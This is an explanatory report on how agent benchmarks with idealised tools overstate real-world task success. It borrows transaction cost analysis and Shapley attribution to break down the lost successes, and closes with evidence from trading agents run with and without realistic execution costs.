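# Why agent benchmarks that assume frictionless tool execution overstate real task success

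## How agent benchmarks run tools, and what real tools do differently

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to pursue a goal, for example by searching the web, looking up a customer in a database or booking a seat. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for judging whether each attempt succeeded. Many well-known benchmarks supply tools that return correct results immediately and behave the same way on every run. Real tools time out, return old data, complete only part of an action, and serve other users at the same time. Friction is anything in tool execution that makes a call slow, incomplete, wrong or dependent on other users, or makes it fail. An agent may complete fewer tasks with friction than without it, and the difference between the two success rates is its execution shortfall.

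### One booking inside a benchmark

The company Sierra released τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in June 2024. The paper *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes the full transcript of one task. A customer named Mia Li wants the cheapest one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. One language model plays the customer, and another, OpenAI's gpt-4o, is the agent.

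At each step the model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness, the software around the model, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read at the next step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a 2023 method, and finds that most agents still use it.

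Mia Li's booking took four tool calls. The first fetched her profile, including her date of birth and payment methods. The second returned two direct flights, leaving at 1 and 6 a.m., and she turned both down. The third returned four routes through Atlanta, two of which left in the evening and cost $255 and $261. She chose the $255 one. The fourth booked it using a $250 travel certificate and $5 from a credit card, and returned a reservation record.

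At the end of the run, a program compares the final database with the single outcome that the task's writers marked as correct, and checks that the agent's messages include any facts the customer asked for. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

Each tool runs a Python function that reads or changes a file of invented data containing 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 cities, and 2,000 reservations. The same call on the same data always gives the same result. The functions return errors only when the request itself is invalid, for instance when the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile.

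### The same booking against a live service

If the same agent served the same customer through a real airline's booking system, several things could go wrong that couldn't in the benchmark.

Latency is the time between a tool call and its result. The fare search may take forty seconds, which may be longer than the customer will wait or the harness's time limit allows.

The search may also fail outright. A failure is visible if it produces an error message or a timeout. A visible failure is transient if repeating the call works, as when the service returns code 429 ("too many requests") but accepts the same search a minute later. It is persistent if repeating the call does not help, as when the airline has retired that search address and every call returns code 404 ("not found").

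Worse, the search may fail silently, returning a well-formed result whose content is wrong, stale or incomplete. For example, it may return yesterday's fares, leading the agent to book a flight that is no longer the cheapest. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a negative stock count after a delayed inventory update. An attentive agent could catch that error because stock can't be negative, but it would need a second source to catch the stale fare.

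Partial failure is a hazard for bookings but not for searches. It occurs when the service carries out only part of an action, or carries it out without the agent receiving confirmation. For example, the airline may reserve the seat and charge the card, but the connection drops before the reservation number arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a booking that never happened. If it tries again, it may buy a second ticket, unless the call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it doesn't repeat its effect. Searches are naturally idempotent, but the airline's programmers have to make bookings so, for example by having the system recognise a repeated request number and return the original reservation.

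Finally, real tools are subject to contention, which is interference between agents, users or programs that need the same data, quota or machine. One of the two evening flights in Mia Li's search results had a single economy seat left. On a real airline, another customer can take that seat between the search and the booking, but in τ-bench it would have stayed available however many messages the conversation took.

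The categories overlap somewhat. A slow call becomes a visible failure when the harness times out, and a 429 error often results from contention for a shared quota.

### Simulated, recorded and live tools

A benchmark designer can supply tools by writing functions that simulate a service, recording and replaying a real service's responses, or letting the agent call the live service.

Well-known agent benchmarks most often simulate their tools. τ-bench still does so after two major revisions. The first added telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent can use tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. The current version, from March 2026, has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). The new domain is banking, where the agent must find the right rule among 698 documents, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement states that success still depends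 on correct updates to a simulated database.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), now in version 4, runs its multi-turn tasks on a simulated file system, a mock social network and a mock ticket system, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026). *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) lists two further sections for agents, Web Search and Memory. BFCL's "Live" label means that users contributed the tasks (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026); it doesn't indicate whether they use live services. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes another benchmark in current use, ToolSandbox, which pairs the agent with a simulated customer. ToolSandbox's tools depend on stored state that earlier calls can change, and some of its tasks are deliberately unsolvable, so the agent should ask a question.

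Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the harness gets a list of tools from the server and calls them in a uniform message format. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026, up from 16,548 about five weeks earlier. MCP standardises the messages but not the tools behind them. The experiments in *Agent-Reflex* put BFCL and ToolSandbox tasks into MCP format, whereas fewer than half of the servers in Afsar's random sample completed the opening exchange.

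### ToolBench and StableToolBench

The best-documented attempt at a large benchmark on live tools is ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *ToolLLM*. They built it on RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer programming interfaces (APIs) for services such as weather, sports results and shopping. They gathered 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464, removing those that did not work, were consistently slow, or had sample replies that were error messages or raw web pages. This filtering removed much of the friction from even a live benchmark before any agent was tested.

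Live answers change, so the team could not write down one correct result per task and had ChatGPT judge each run. They stressed that a fair comparison needs every model to face the same version of the interfaces. Under their rules for the judge, an agent that tried all its tools, received nothing useful and gave up counted as a pass. The pass rate could therefore include unfinished tasks, and an outage did not necessarily lower a ToolBench score.

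Within months, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, reran four of the original set-ups on one group of tasks and got lower pass rates for all of them. ToolLLaMA, the model Qin's team trained, fell from 57 to 34 percent with its stronger search method, while GPT-3.5 with the same method fell only from 54.5 to 53.2 percent. They then called the interfaces one by one, and 44.4 percent of the calls succeeded.

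That last figure needs care because 4,247 of the 8,095 calls classed as "not available" failed through parsing errors in the benchmark's own copy of the documentation. Dead connections, missing pages, changed parameters and miscellaneous errors account for the other 3,848, about 23 percent of all calls, and a further 6 percent failed for lack of authorisation. The judge was also inconsistent, rating between 116 and 168 of the same 200 tasks solvable across six runs. Changing interfaces and an unreliable judge both moved the scores, and these data don't show how much each contributed.

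StableToolBench replaces the live interfaces with a virtual server, which works in three steps:

1. The server looks for the identical request in a store of recorded responses, about 165,000 of them in February 2024.
2. If the request is not there, the server calls the real interface.
3. If that call fails, gpt-4-turbo invents a reply from the documentation and up to five recorded examples.

The server saves replies from either of the last two steps for reuse. The instructions for gpt-4-turbo require it to leave the error field empty. Guo and colleagues ask only that an invented reply be plausible, so any reasonable temperature is acceptable for a question about today's weather.

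They tested the design by switching tools off. On the original ToolBench setup, scores dropped markedly as more tools failed. With the virtual server, GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate was 73.2 percent with every tool working and 74.2 percent with half of them down. This stability is useful in a benchmark because two laboratories can run the same test a year apart and compare results, but it also means that an outage of half the tools does not lower the score. Nor can the benchmark include failures that clear on a second attempt, because the store always gives the same reply to the same request.

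Other researchers accepted this trade-off. *CodeTool* (2025) switched to StableToolBench because so many of the original tools had become inaccessible, and *ParaTool* (2026) still uses it. In a successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a three-way tension between stability, scale and realism, and try to ease it by training a model to imitate more than 7,000 real interfaces. For the training data, they attempted each request up to three times and discarded the unsuccessful calls, except for about 10,000 that had failed because of missing or incorrect parameters. The model therefore learned to reject bad requests but had almost no examples of a service being down.

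### Gaps with other causes

Benchmark scores can also differ from results in real use for reasons unrelated to tool execution, and it is easy to blame friction for the whole difference.

The first is that the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a checker can pick out the good attempt. For customer service, where each customer gets one attempt, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

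$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. Three successes in four runs of one task give a pass@2 of 1 and a pass^2 of one half. With k = 1 the two measures coincide.

In 2024 gpt-4o passed about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try (pass^1) and less than 25 percent on all eight tries (pass^8). If every task had carried the same 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Newer models do far better on those tasks, but the pattern returns on harder ones. Sierra reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 passed 25.5 percent of the banking tasks on the first try and 9.3 percent on all four tries. Tool friction causes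 none of this decline, because the tools and starting data are identical in every run of τ-bench and only the text that the two language models produce varies.

Grading errors can also make scores too low or too high. The current τ-bench corrects airline, retail and telecom tasks in which the expected actions were wrong or ambiguous, so an agent could previously do the right thing and be marked wrong. *TAU-bench Airline* records that a Princeton leaderboard withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test. Afsar cites an audit by Bhat and colleagues in which automatic graders and humans disagreed in 18.5 percent of cases across four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL version 4. Albayaydh and colleagues treat such measurement faults as separate from failures in using tools, which seems right.

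The choice of tasks also matters. Afsar compared the wording of tool descriptions and found that 16.7 percent of BFCL's distinct tools had a near-duplicate in the collection, against 2.8 percent of tools on working MCP servers. In a third collection, UltraTool, the figure was 0.3 percent, so invented tools are not generally this repetitive. The way customers talk to an agent matters too. In Sierra's voice version of τ-bench, agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks over clean audio and 26 to 38 percent once the call had background noise and interruptions. That drop comes from difficulty hearing the customer and would occur even with flawless tools.

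### Fault injection

An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of friction alone must add it while keeping the agent, tasks and grading fixed. Fault injection does this by causing chosen failures and measuring their effect. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) borrows the practice from chaos engineering, in which Netflix engineers caused failures in their own running systems to see whether the service kept working.

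Gupta's benchmark includes flight booking and checks at the end that the right passenger holds a confirmed reservation. A small program wraps each tool and randomly selects a fault, or none, at every call. If there is no fault, the tool runs as usual. If a retry could clear the fault, as with a timeout, the wrapper returns an error message instead of running the tool. For other faults, such as stale data, the wrapper runs the tool and alters the result.

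Zhu and colleagues fix in advance which step of a task will fail and what the agent will see. Every model meets the same faulty response, which makes models easier to compare. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, and a persistent one affects every call to it. Random faults are more like those of a live service, but an agent that makes more calls runs into more of them, and two agents on the same task may face quite different faults. The experimenter chooses the failure rate in both methods, so neither measures how often real tools fail.

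Both methods also miss calls that take effect but still return an error, such as a booking that times out after the airline has charged the card. When either injector returns an error, it does not run the call, so a timeout on a booking always means that no booking was made and that retrying is safe.

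## Splitting the gap with transaction cost analysis

Injecting several kinds of fault at once shows how far an agent's score falls, but not how much each kind contributed. Similarly, a portfolio that does well on paper usually earns less once someone has to buy the shares, and investors use transaction cost analysis to divide the difference among its causes. Much of this method applies to agents, though some of its terms fit better than others.

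### Paper portfolios and real ones

*Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) defines a paper portfolio as all the positions an investor decides to hold, bought at the midpoint between the quoted buying and selling prices at the moment of decision. These purchases are imaginary, so there are no commissions or taxes and none are missed. Treynor suggested in 1981 measuring trading costs by comparing a paper portfolio with the real one. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) named the difference implementation shortfall, which is the paper return minus the actual return.

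Leinweber's example is Value Line, which recommended stocks in a newsletter and also ran a fund. From 1979 to 1991, the newsletter's paper portfolio returned 26.2 percent a year and the fund 16.1 percent, although the fund made the same trades. Over twelve years, $1 grows to about $16 at the paper portfolio's rate and $6 at the fund's. The fund traded shortly after publication so that subscribers could go first, and their buying may have raised the prices the fund paid.

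*Transaction costs* (Hasbrouck, 2015) says that Perold's original measure already included delay, along with fees, the effect of trading on prices, and the cost of uncompleted purchases. Wayne Wagner later made delay a separate term, which changed how investors label the shortfall but not its size. AnalystPrep's *Measurement and Determination of Cost of Trade* dates this change to 1991, while *Effective Trade Execution* (Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia, 2012) credits a 2001 article by Wagner and Glass.

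Suppose an investor decides to buy $X$ shares when the price is $P_d$. The order reaches the market at price $P_0$, the broker buys $S$ of the shares at an average price of $P_f$, and the price ends the period at $P_N$. The paper gain is $X(P_N-P_d)$ and the actual gain is $S(P_N-P_f)$ minus fees. Subtracting one from the other, and treating the $S$ purchased shares separately from the $X-S$ missed ones, gives

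$$\text{shortfall} = \underbrace{S(P_0-P_d)}_{\text{delay}}+\underbrace{S(P_f-P_0)}_{\text{trading}}+\underbrace{(X-S)(P_N-P_d)}_{\text{unfilled shares}}+\text{fees}.$$

Cesari and colleagues print the delay term with its sign reversed, so a price rise before the order would count as a saving for the buyer.

For example, a fund manager decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00. By the time the order goes out the price is $50.20. The broker manages to buy 800 shares at an average of $50.50 and charges $20, and the price finishes at $51.50. On paper the manager gained $1.50 on each of 1,000 shares, or $1,500. In reality the fund gained $1.00 on each of 800 shares and paid the fee, which leaves $780. The shortfall is $720:

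- $160 for delay (800 shares × $0.20)
- $240 for trading (800 shares × $0.30)
- $300 for unfilled shares (200 shares × $1.50)
- $20 in fees

The trade determines the total shortfall, but how it is divided is partly a convention. The manager could argue that the delay affected all 1,000 shares, including the 200 the broker never bought. Delay would then cost $200 and the unfilled shares $260, and the total would still be $720. Bhuyan, Singh and Khandoker (2017), in *Implementation Shortfall in Transaction Cost Analysis*, compared three published ways of classifying the costs and found that all three give the same shortfall.

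### From shares to tool calls

The mapping from these terms to AI agents is original to this report and is not an established method. Other researchers have studied several of its parts separately, and the sources below support those parts but not the analogy with trading.

Delay corresponds to latency and stale information. An agent that finds a $255 fare and takes three minutes to book it runs the same risk as the manager whose order went out late. Stale information does similar damage, but an agent reading yesterday's fares decides wrongly from the start, whereas the manager's decision was right when it was made. A tool result that was never right fits the delay term only loosely, but no other term fits it better.

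*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, warns that simulated worlds that pause for the agent hide latency, cost and risk. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) criticises standard reports for counting an agent's successes without showing whether it acted in time, and proposes reporting how often it misses a deadline. It also proposes a measure called slack, which doesn't depend on hardware speed. If a countdown link stays open for $R$ of the agent's turns and the agent clicks it on turn $r$, the slack is $(R-r+1)/R$, or zero if the agent misses it. Clicking on the fourth of five turns gives a slack of 0.4.

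The trading term includes market impact, the effect of an investor's own orders on the price. *Executing with impact* (2016), from the investment firm CFM, explains that a fund's buying can push up the price and make its later purchases more expensive. Without this effect, a fund could scale up any strategy indefinitely. The equivalent for agents is contention caused by the operator's own load. One agent that makes ten searches a minute stays well within a quota of 100. Twenty copies make 200, and the service rejects half the searches with "too many requests" errors. A benchmark that gives each agent a private copy of the database cannot detect this contention.

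Contention from other users is different because it would occur whether or not the agent ran, like price changes that the trade didn't cause. The trading term mixes the two effects as well, since the price may drift for unrelated reasons while the broker is buying.

Unfilled shares correspond to abandoned tasks, where the agent gives up or the harness stops it. Hasbrouck shows how easily an analyst can overlook them. A fund sends 100 orders to buy immediately and 100 orders that wait at the lower quoted price. The immediate orders cost 5 cents a share more than the midpoint, and the waiting orders that are filled cost 5 cents less, so waiting looks better. But the waiting orders go unfilled when the price rises, so the fund misses the shares that did best. In Hasbrouck's simple model, waiting has no advantage once the fund must buy the missing shares at the end of the day.

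An evaluator makes the same mistake by discarding runs that ended in a tool outage. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, outages stop 20 of them, and it completes 60 of the other 80. Its success rate on those 80 is 75 percent, but only 60 percent of the customers got what they asked for.

For agents, the equivalent of fees is retries, tokens and time. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support from 6,814 agent runs. They put random errors into the models' weights, not into the tools, and found that agents could recover and still complete tasks correctly, but used more computation. A tool failure that an agent overcomes by retrying should likewise leave the success rate unchanged while increasing the computation used.

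In trading, all the terms are in dollars and can be added together. Agents have no common unit, because nobody has agreed what a failed task costs. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore separates whether a system reaches the required end state from the burden of getting there, including time, tokens, retries and money. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* proposes dividing total cost by the number of verified successes. If 100 runs cost 50 cents each and 80 succeed, each success costs about 63 cents. If friction raises the cost of a run to 65 cents and only 57 succeed, each success costs $1.14.

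Under a fixed budget, fees such as retries can also cause failures. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) limits the steps, tool calls and retries in each task, so an agent that spends its calls on retries may run out before it finishes. With a larger budget, the same agent would complete the task but use more calls.

Harmful side effects, such as a duplicated payment, have no clean counterpart in transaction cost analysis. The formula assumes that the broker buys at most the number of shares ordered. If the broker in the example had bought 1,200 by mistake, the calculated shortfall would have dropped from $720 to $320, because the surplus shares also rose in value. A customer gets no such gain when an agent books a second plane ticket by mistake. τ-bench's check of the final database would fail that run, but a checker that only looked for a confirmed reservation would pass it. Even a recorded failure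 understates the harm, because the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. An evaluator should count such harms separately.

Another weakness of the mapping is that it mixes causes with outcomes. A slow search may lead an agent to abandon a task, and an evaluator could then count the loss under both delay and abandonment. The trading formula avoids double counting because the broker either buys a share or doesn't, and each cent of price movement falls into one period. For agent tasks, an experimenter can avoid it by sorting losses by the friction that caused them, which requires running the agent with different frictions switched on.

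### Measuring the execution shortfall

The frictionless score, $F$, is the task success rate when every tool call works at once and as documented. The realised success rate, $R$, is the success rate of the same agent on the same tasks under real execution conditions. The execution shortfall is

$$E = F - R,$$

in percentage points. It covers lost successes only, so higher costs and harmful side effects need their own figures. It can be negative if the agent does better with friction.

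*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) uses a similar name for a different gap, and reviews trials in which AI tools delivered less than people had expected. In one trial, 16 experienced software developers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster but took 19 percent longer. Lobentanzer blames poor integration into people's work, the time they spend checking output, and mismatched measures, all of which could occur even if an agent's tools worked flawlessly.

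Investors observe their actual return and calculate the paper return, whereas benchmark readers have a published frictionless score but no real success rate. To estimate that rate, an experimenter has to recreate real conditions, and the estimate is only as realistic as the frictions chosen. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, deliberately sets its fault rate above realistic levels. This helps reveal differences between interfaces, but the resulting loss isn't an estimate of what an operator would lose in practice.

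The effect of friction is easier to measure for agents than for trades. Leinweber points out that nobody can measure the true cost of a trade, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without it. With a simulated service, however, an experimenter can reset the database and run the same task with and without friction.

The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the agent on the benchmark's original tools.
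2. Put the fault-injecting wrapper around the tools, but have it pass every call and result through unchanged. This is the pass-through control.
3. Switch on one friction and run the same tasks again.
4. Leave that friction on, add another, and repeat until all of them are on.

Everything else stays fixed. The control is necessary because a wrapper may itself slow the calls down or change the format of a result.

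Published experiments already use parts of this design. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) uses a ladder with a single friction, rejecting tool calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even the 0.1 rate noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) pairs its runs by task and random seed and subtracts each baseline result from the faulty one. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same seeded faults in each condition, and *ToolMisuseBench* stores a fixed plan of faults with each task.

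The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Condition | Successes in 100 tasks | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original tools | 80 | |
| Pass-through control | 78 | −2 |
| Add transient errors | 70 | −8 |
| Add latency | 66 | −4 |
| Add stale results | 60 | −6 |
| Add contention | 57 | −3 |

The execution shortfall is 78 − 57 = 21 points. Starting from the original 80 would add two points that were lost with no friction turned on, so they come from the wrapper or from chance. The remaining steps add up to 21 by construction, just as the trading terms add up to $720.

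If the experimenter treats the conditions as independent samples, the total shortfall of 21 points has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 6.5 points. Its 95 percent interval is roughly 8 to 34 points, so it is clearly above zero. The 3-point loss from contention has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be due to chance. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 4,850 runs in each condition.

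Pairing results by task makes the estimated drop more precise. Suppose 11 tasks succeeded under the control and failed once transient errors were on, while 3 did the reverse. The 8-point drop then has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 6.2 if the experimenter ignores which tasks changed. Pairing can't remove the variation between an agent's runs of the same task, though.

### How the order of the frictions changes the split

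Adding the same frictions in another order would leave the total at 21 but could change every step. Banks have the same problem when they compare forecasts. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) considers two forecasts of loan losses made a year apart. The loans, the economic scenario and the model have all changed in between. Analysts commonly replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast each time. The steps always add up to the full difference, but the amount assigned to each input generally depends on when the analyst replaced it, because the inputs interact.

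Suppose timeouts alone lower an agent's score by 6 points, stale results alone also lower it by 6, and the two together lower it by 15. This could happen if the agent normally handles a timeout by consulting a second source, and that source is the one with stale data. An experimenter who adds the two faults one at a time will attribute 6 points to whichever comes first and 9 to the other, and neither order is more correct.

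The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging each friction's effect over all the orders. Each friction gets (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 points, and the two shares add up to 15. The method also works when frictions overlap. If both mostly make the same tasks fail, so that each alone lowers the score by 6 points but together they lower it by only 8, each gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points.

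For a set $N$ of $k$ frictions, let $v(A)$ be the number of points lost when only the frictions in $A$ are on. The share of friction $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(k-|A|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the extra loss from switching on friction $i$ when those in $A$ are already on. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the frictions in $A$ come before $i$. With two frictions, each of the two cases has a weight of one half.

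*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists this rule's advantages. The shares add up to the total, two frictions with identical effects in every combination get equal shares, and a friction that never changes the result gets zero.

Calculating the shares exactly requires a larger experiment. Mei and Lin note that it may need a run for every combination of inputs, and $k$ inputs have $2^k$ combinations. The four frictions in the invented table have 16 combinations, and the ladder tested only five, counting the control. Testing all 16 on 100 tasks would take 1,600 runs, and ten frictions would need 1,024 combinations. Noise in the individual conditions also carries through to the shares.

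Every combination must also make sense. Mei and Lin give the example of a model version that only works with a particular data format, and advise analysts to treat such dependent inputs as one. Likewise, if "too many requests" errors arise only when several agents share a quota, an experimenter can't switch on those errors without the contention that causes them, and should treat the two as a single friction. The analysis then can't measure any interaction between them.

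A Shapley share divides the total loss among the frictions, but an engineer usually wants to know how much fixing one of them would help. In the example with timeouts and stale results, eliminating timeouts would reduce the loss from 15 points to 6, a gain of 9, although their Shapley share is only 7.5. Someone choosing what to repair should therefore run the agent with every friction on except the one they might fix.

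Researchers have already applied Shapley values to agents' internal parts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides task success among four modules, of which reasoning and action contributed most. When the experimenters replaced the default model used as a baseline, the values changed, although the ranking of the tested models was 85 percent consistent. A split among frictions would probably also depend on the agent, so shares measured on one model may not apply to another.

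### Where agents differ from trades

A trade can lose a few cents, but most benchmarks score a task as 1 or 0. If the price moves 20 cents against a trader during a delay, the trader loses 20 cents a share. A 20-second delay doesn't affect an agent's score if the deadline is 30 seconds away, but it makes the whole task fail if the deadline is 10 seconds away. Doubling a friction may therefore have no effect or a very large one, so an experimenter can't safely extrapolate from the settings tested.

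Binary scores also make it impossible to measure the shortfall from a single run, since an agent that fails with friction might have failed anyway. Market impact is similarly hard to see in a single trade. *Trades, Quotes and Prices* (2018) observes that the price falls after about half of all purchases, so impact becomes visible only after careful averaging. Agent runs need averaging too, but an average of binary scores discards much of what happened in each run. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs may contain the same injected fault and end with the same outcome even though the agents had different information. One agent may have ignored a later tool call that exposed the error, while the other saw nothing that contradicted the false result. Both runs score 0, although only the first agent had a chance to catch the error.

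A more serious difference is that agents change their plans. In Hasbrouck's account of Perold's measure, the paper and actual portfolios hold the same securities at all times, so an analyst can compare them purchase by purchase. An agent whose flight search fails may try another tool or ask the customer about a different date. From then on, the runs with and without friction consist of different calls, so the experimenter can't match them up and measure the loss from each.

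The problem also arises in trading when a computer program decides what to buy next. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test such programs on past prices, concludes that subtracting costs from a fixed record of trades isn't enough if latency or a shortage of capital would have changed later trades. The tester has to rerun the program under those conditions. Xue (2026) did this in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, and a few of the trading policies earned slightly more with friction than without it.

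Something similar could happen to an agent that rereads its instructions after an error message and notices an unrelated mistake. The execution shortfall allows for such cases because it compares whole runs. An evaluator can't work out the realised success rate just by marking some of the calls in a frictionless run's log as failed.

Finally, even some finance researchers object to implementation shortfall. Hu (2004), in *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry*, argues that it mostly records market movement. Using data from institutional investors, Hu split the cost of each group of trades into market movement and the difference between the price paid and the average price during trading. Market movement alone accounted for 90.4 percent of the variation in cost, and the price difference alone for 5.7 percent. Hu measured costs from the previous day's closing price. Measuring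 from the moment of decision would leave the market less time to move, so the imbalance might be smaller.

The usual alternative is to compare the price paid with the day's average price. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, objects in a summary that this hides market impact, which implementation shortfall captures. A large order raises the average it is judged against. Hu concludes that implementation shortfall is suited to measuring the cost of following an investment strategy, while a comparison with the average price is suited to measuring how well the broker carried out the order.

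Hu's criticism applies fully to anyone who subtracts an agent's success rate in a deployed product from its benchmark score, because the difference can have many causes besides the tools. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by holding everything else constant, but it can then miss some of the harm that delays cause. If fares in the simulated airline never change, a slow booking never becomes more expensive, and latency looks harmless unless the agent hits a time limit. To measure that harm, the experimenter has to let the simulated world change while the agent waits, and replay the same changes in the run without delays.

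The distinction between the cost of a strategy and the quality of its execution is also useful for agents. The execution shortfall indicates what an operator loses by running an agent on imperfect tools. It is a poor guide to how well the agent handles failures, because an agent with reliable tools may have a small shortfall and no ability to recover. The recovery rate, the share of encountered failures after which the agent still gets the result it needs, is a better guide. If one agent recovers from 5 of 10 failures and another from 90 of 100, the second handles failures much better but has twice as many unrecovered ones, so it may well have the larger shortfall.

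## Trading agents tested with and without execution costs

Some AI agents trade shares and other assets, so transaction cost analysis applies to them literally. Researchers have run such agents on the same prices with and without realistic execution. Friction usually lowered returns and sometimes changed which agent ranked first.

### What a backtest leaves out

A backtest runs a trading strategy over past or simulated prices to calculate what it would have earned. At each step the agent receives the prices so far and decides what to buy or sell, and a program updates the agent's imaginary holdings. The program needs a rule for whether each order goes through (a fill) and at what price. The simplest rule fills every order in full at the closing price.

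Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that an agent can't normally trade at the closing price it used to make its decision, because the market has closed by the time anyone knows that price. A rule that allows this also ignores the spread (the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices) and slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price it gets).

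Many studies of trading agents report little or nothing about execution costs. Costs were relevant to 14 of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed. Seven of the 14 documented costs in part, and seven not at all. One of the partial cases stated only that it had left execution costs out. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) found usable information on costs or trading volume in 14 of 30 studies, and *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found explicit costs in 47 of 80. The reviews used different samples and standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

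Costs roughly halved the measured performance of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play roles such as analyst and trader, in a reproduction attempt cited by Xu and colleagues. On five stocks over one year, its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The published results aren't detailed enough to recalculate either number.

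Agents that run on live prices may still make only simulated trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of agents that traded from June to August 2026. Most of the fleet's trades were simulated and had no slippage. Over 48 hours, a quota error also left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without their intended protective orders. No rule about prices would capture this partial failure, in which the agent took on risk without the protection.

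### Lower returns from the same strategy

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, introduced TradeArena, a program for testing trading agents under different execution rules. One experiment ran the same strategy under three of them:

| Execution | Mean return | Fill rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 48.6% | 96.5% |
| Realistic | 42.3% | 87.6% |
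| Slow and constrained | 33.0% | 72.2% |

The strategy traded three simulated assets over 120 decisions, and each figure is an average over three random seeds (3, 7 and 11). It followed a fixed rule based on price trends and simulated news. No language model was involved, so the results show how execution affects a fixed rule but not how a language model would cope with it. In a larger test with 30 seeds, the mean return was 45.8 percent with ideal execution and 40.6 percent with realistic execution, and the 95 percent intervals did not overlap.

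Xue also worsened individual conditions, starting from realistic execution. Higher costs lowered the return by 4.0 points, scarcer trading volume by 0.6, and longer delays by 14.7. These differences depend on how much Xue worsened each condition, so they don't establish that delay generally reduces returns the most.

The gap was much larger on real prices for the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The strategy returned 96.5 percent with ideal execution and 13.6 percent with realistic execution, which rejected 62 of its orders. Buying and holding the same assets returned 14.3 percent under realistic execution. Someone who saw only the ideal backtest would have concluded that the strategy was far better than buying and holding, when it was slightly worse. The test used a single price history dominated by two volatile cryptocurrencies, so the size of the gap may not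 be typical.

### Changes in ranking

A frictionless leaderboard would still rank agents correctly if friction lowered every agent's score by the same amount. Xue tested this in the October 2026 study of execution assumptions, using TradeArena's code. Xue ran twelve trading policies on the same simulated prices under six execution settings. Seven were conventional strategies, such as buying and holding, and five used language models. Each model scored each asset between −1 and 1, and shared code turned the scores into orders.

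| Setting | Delay (time steps) | Most of the volume an order can take | Spread (basis points) | Impact coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near-ideal | 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.15 |
| Slow | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Limited volume | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 | 0.30 |

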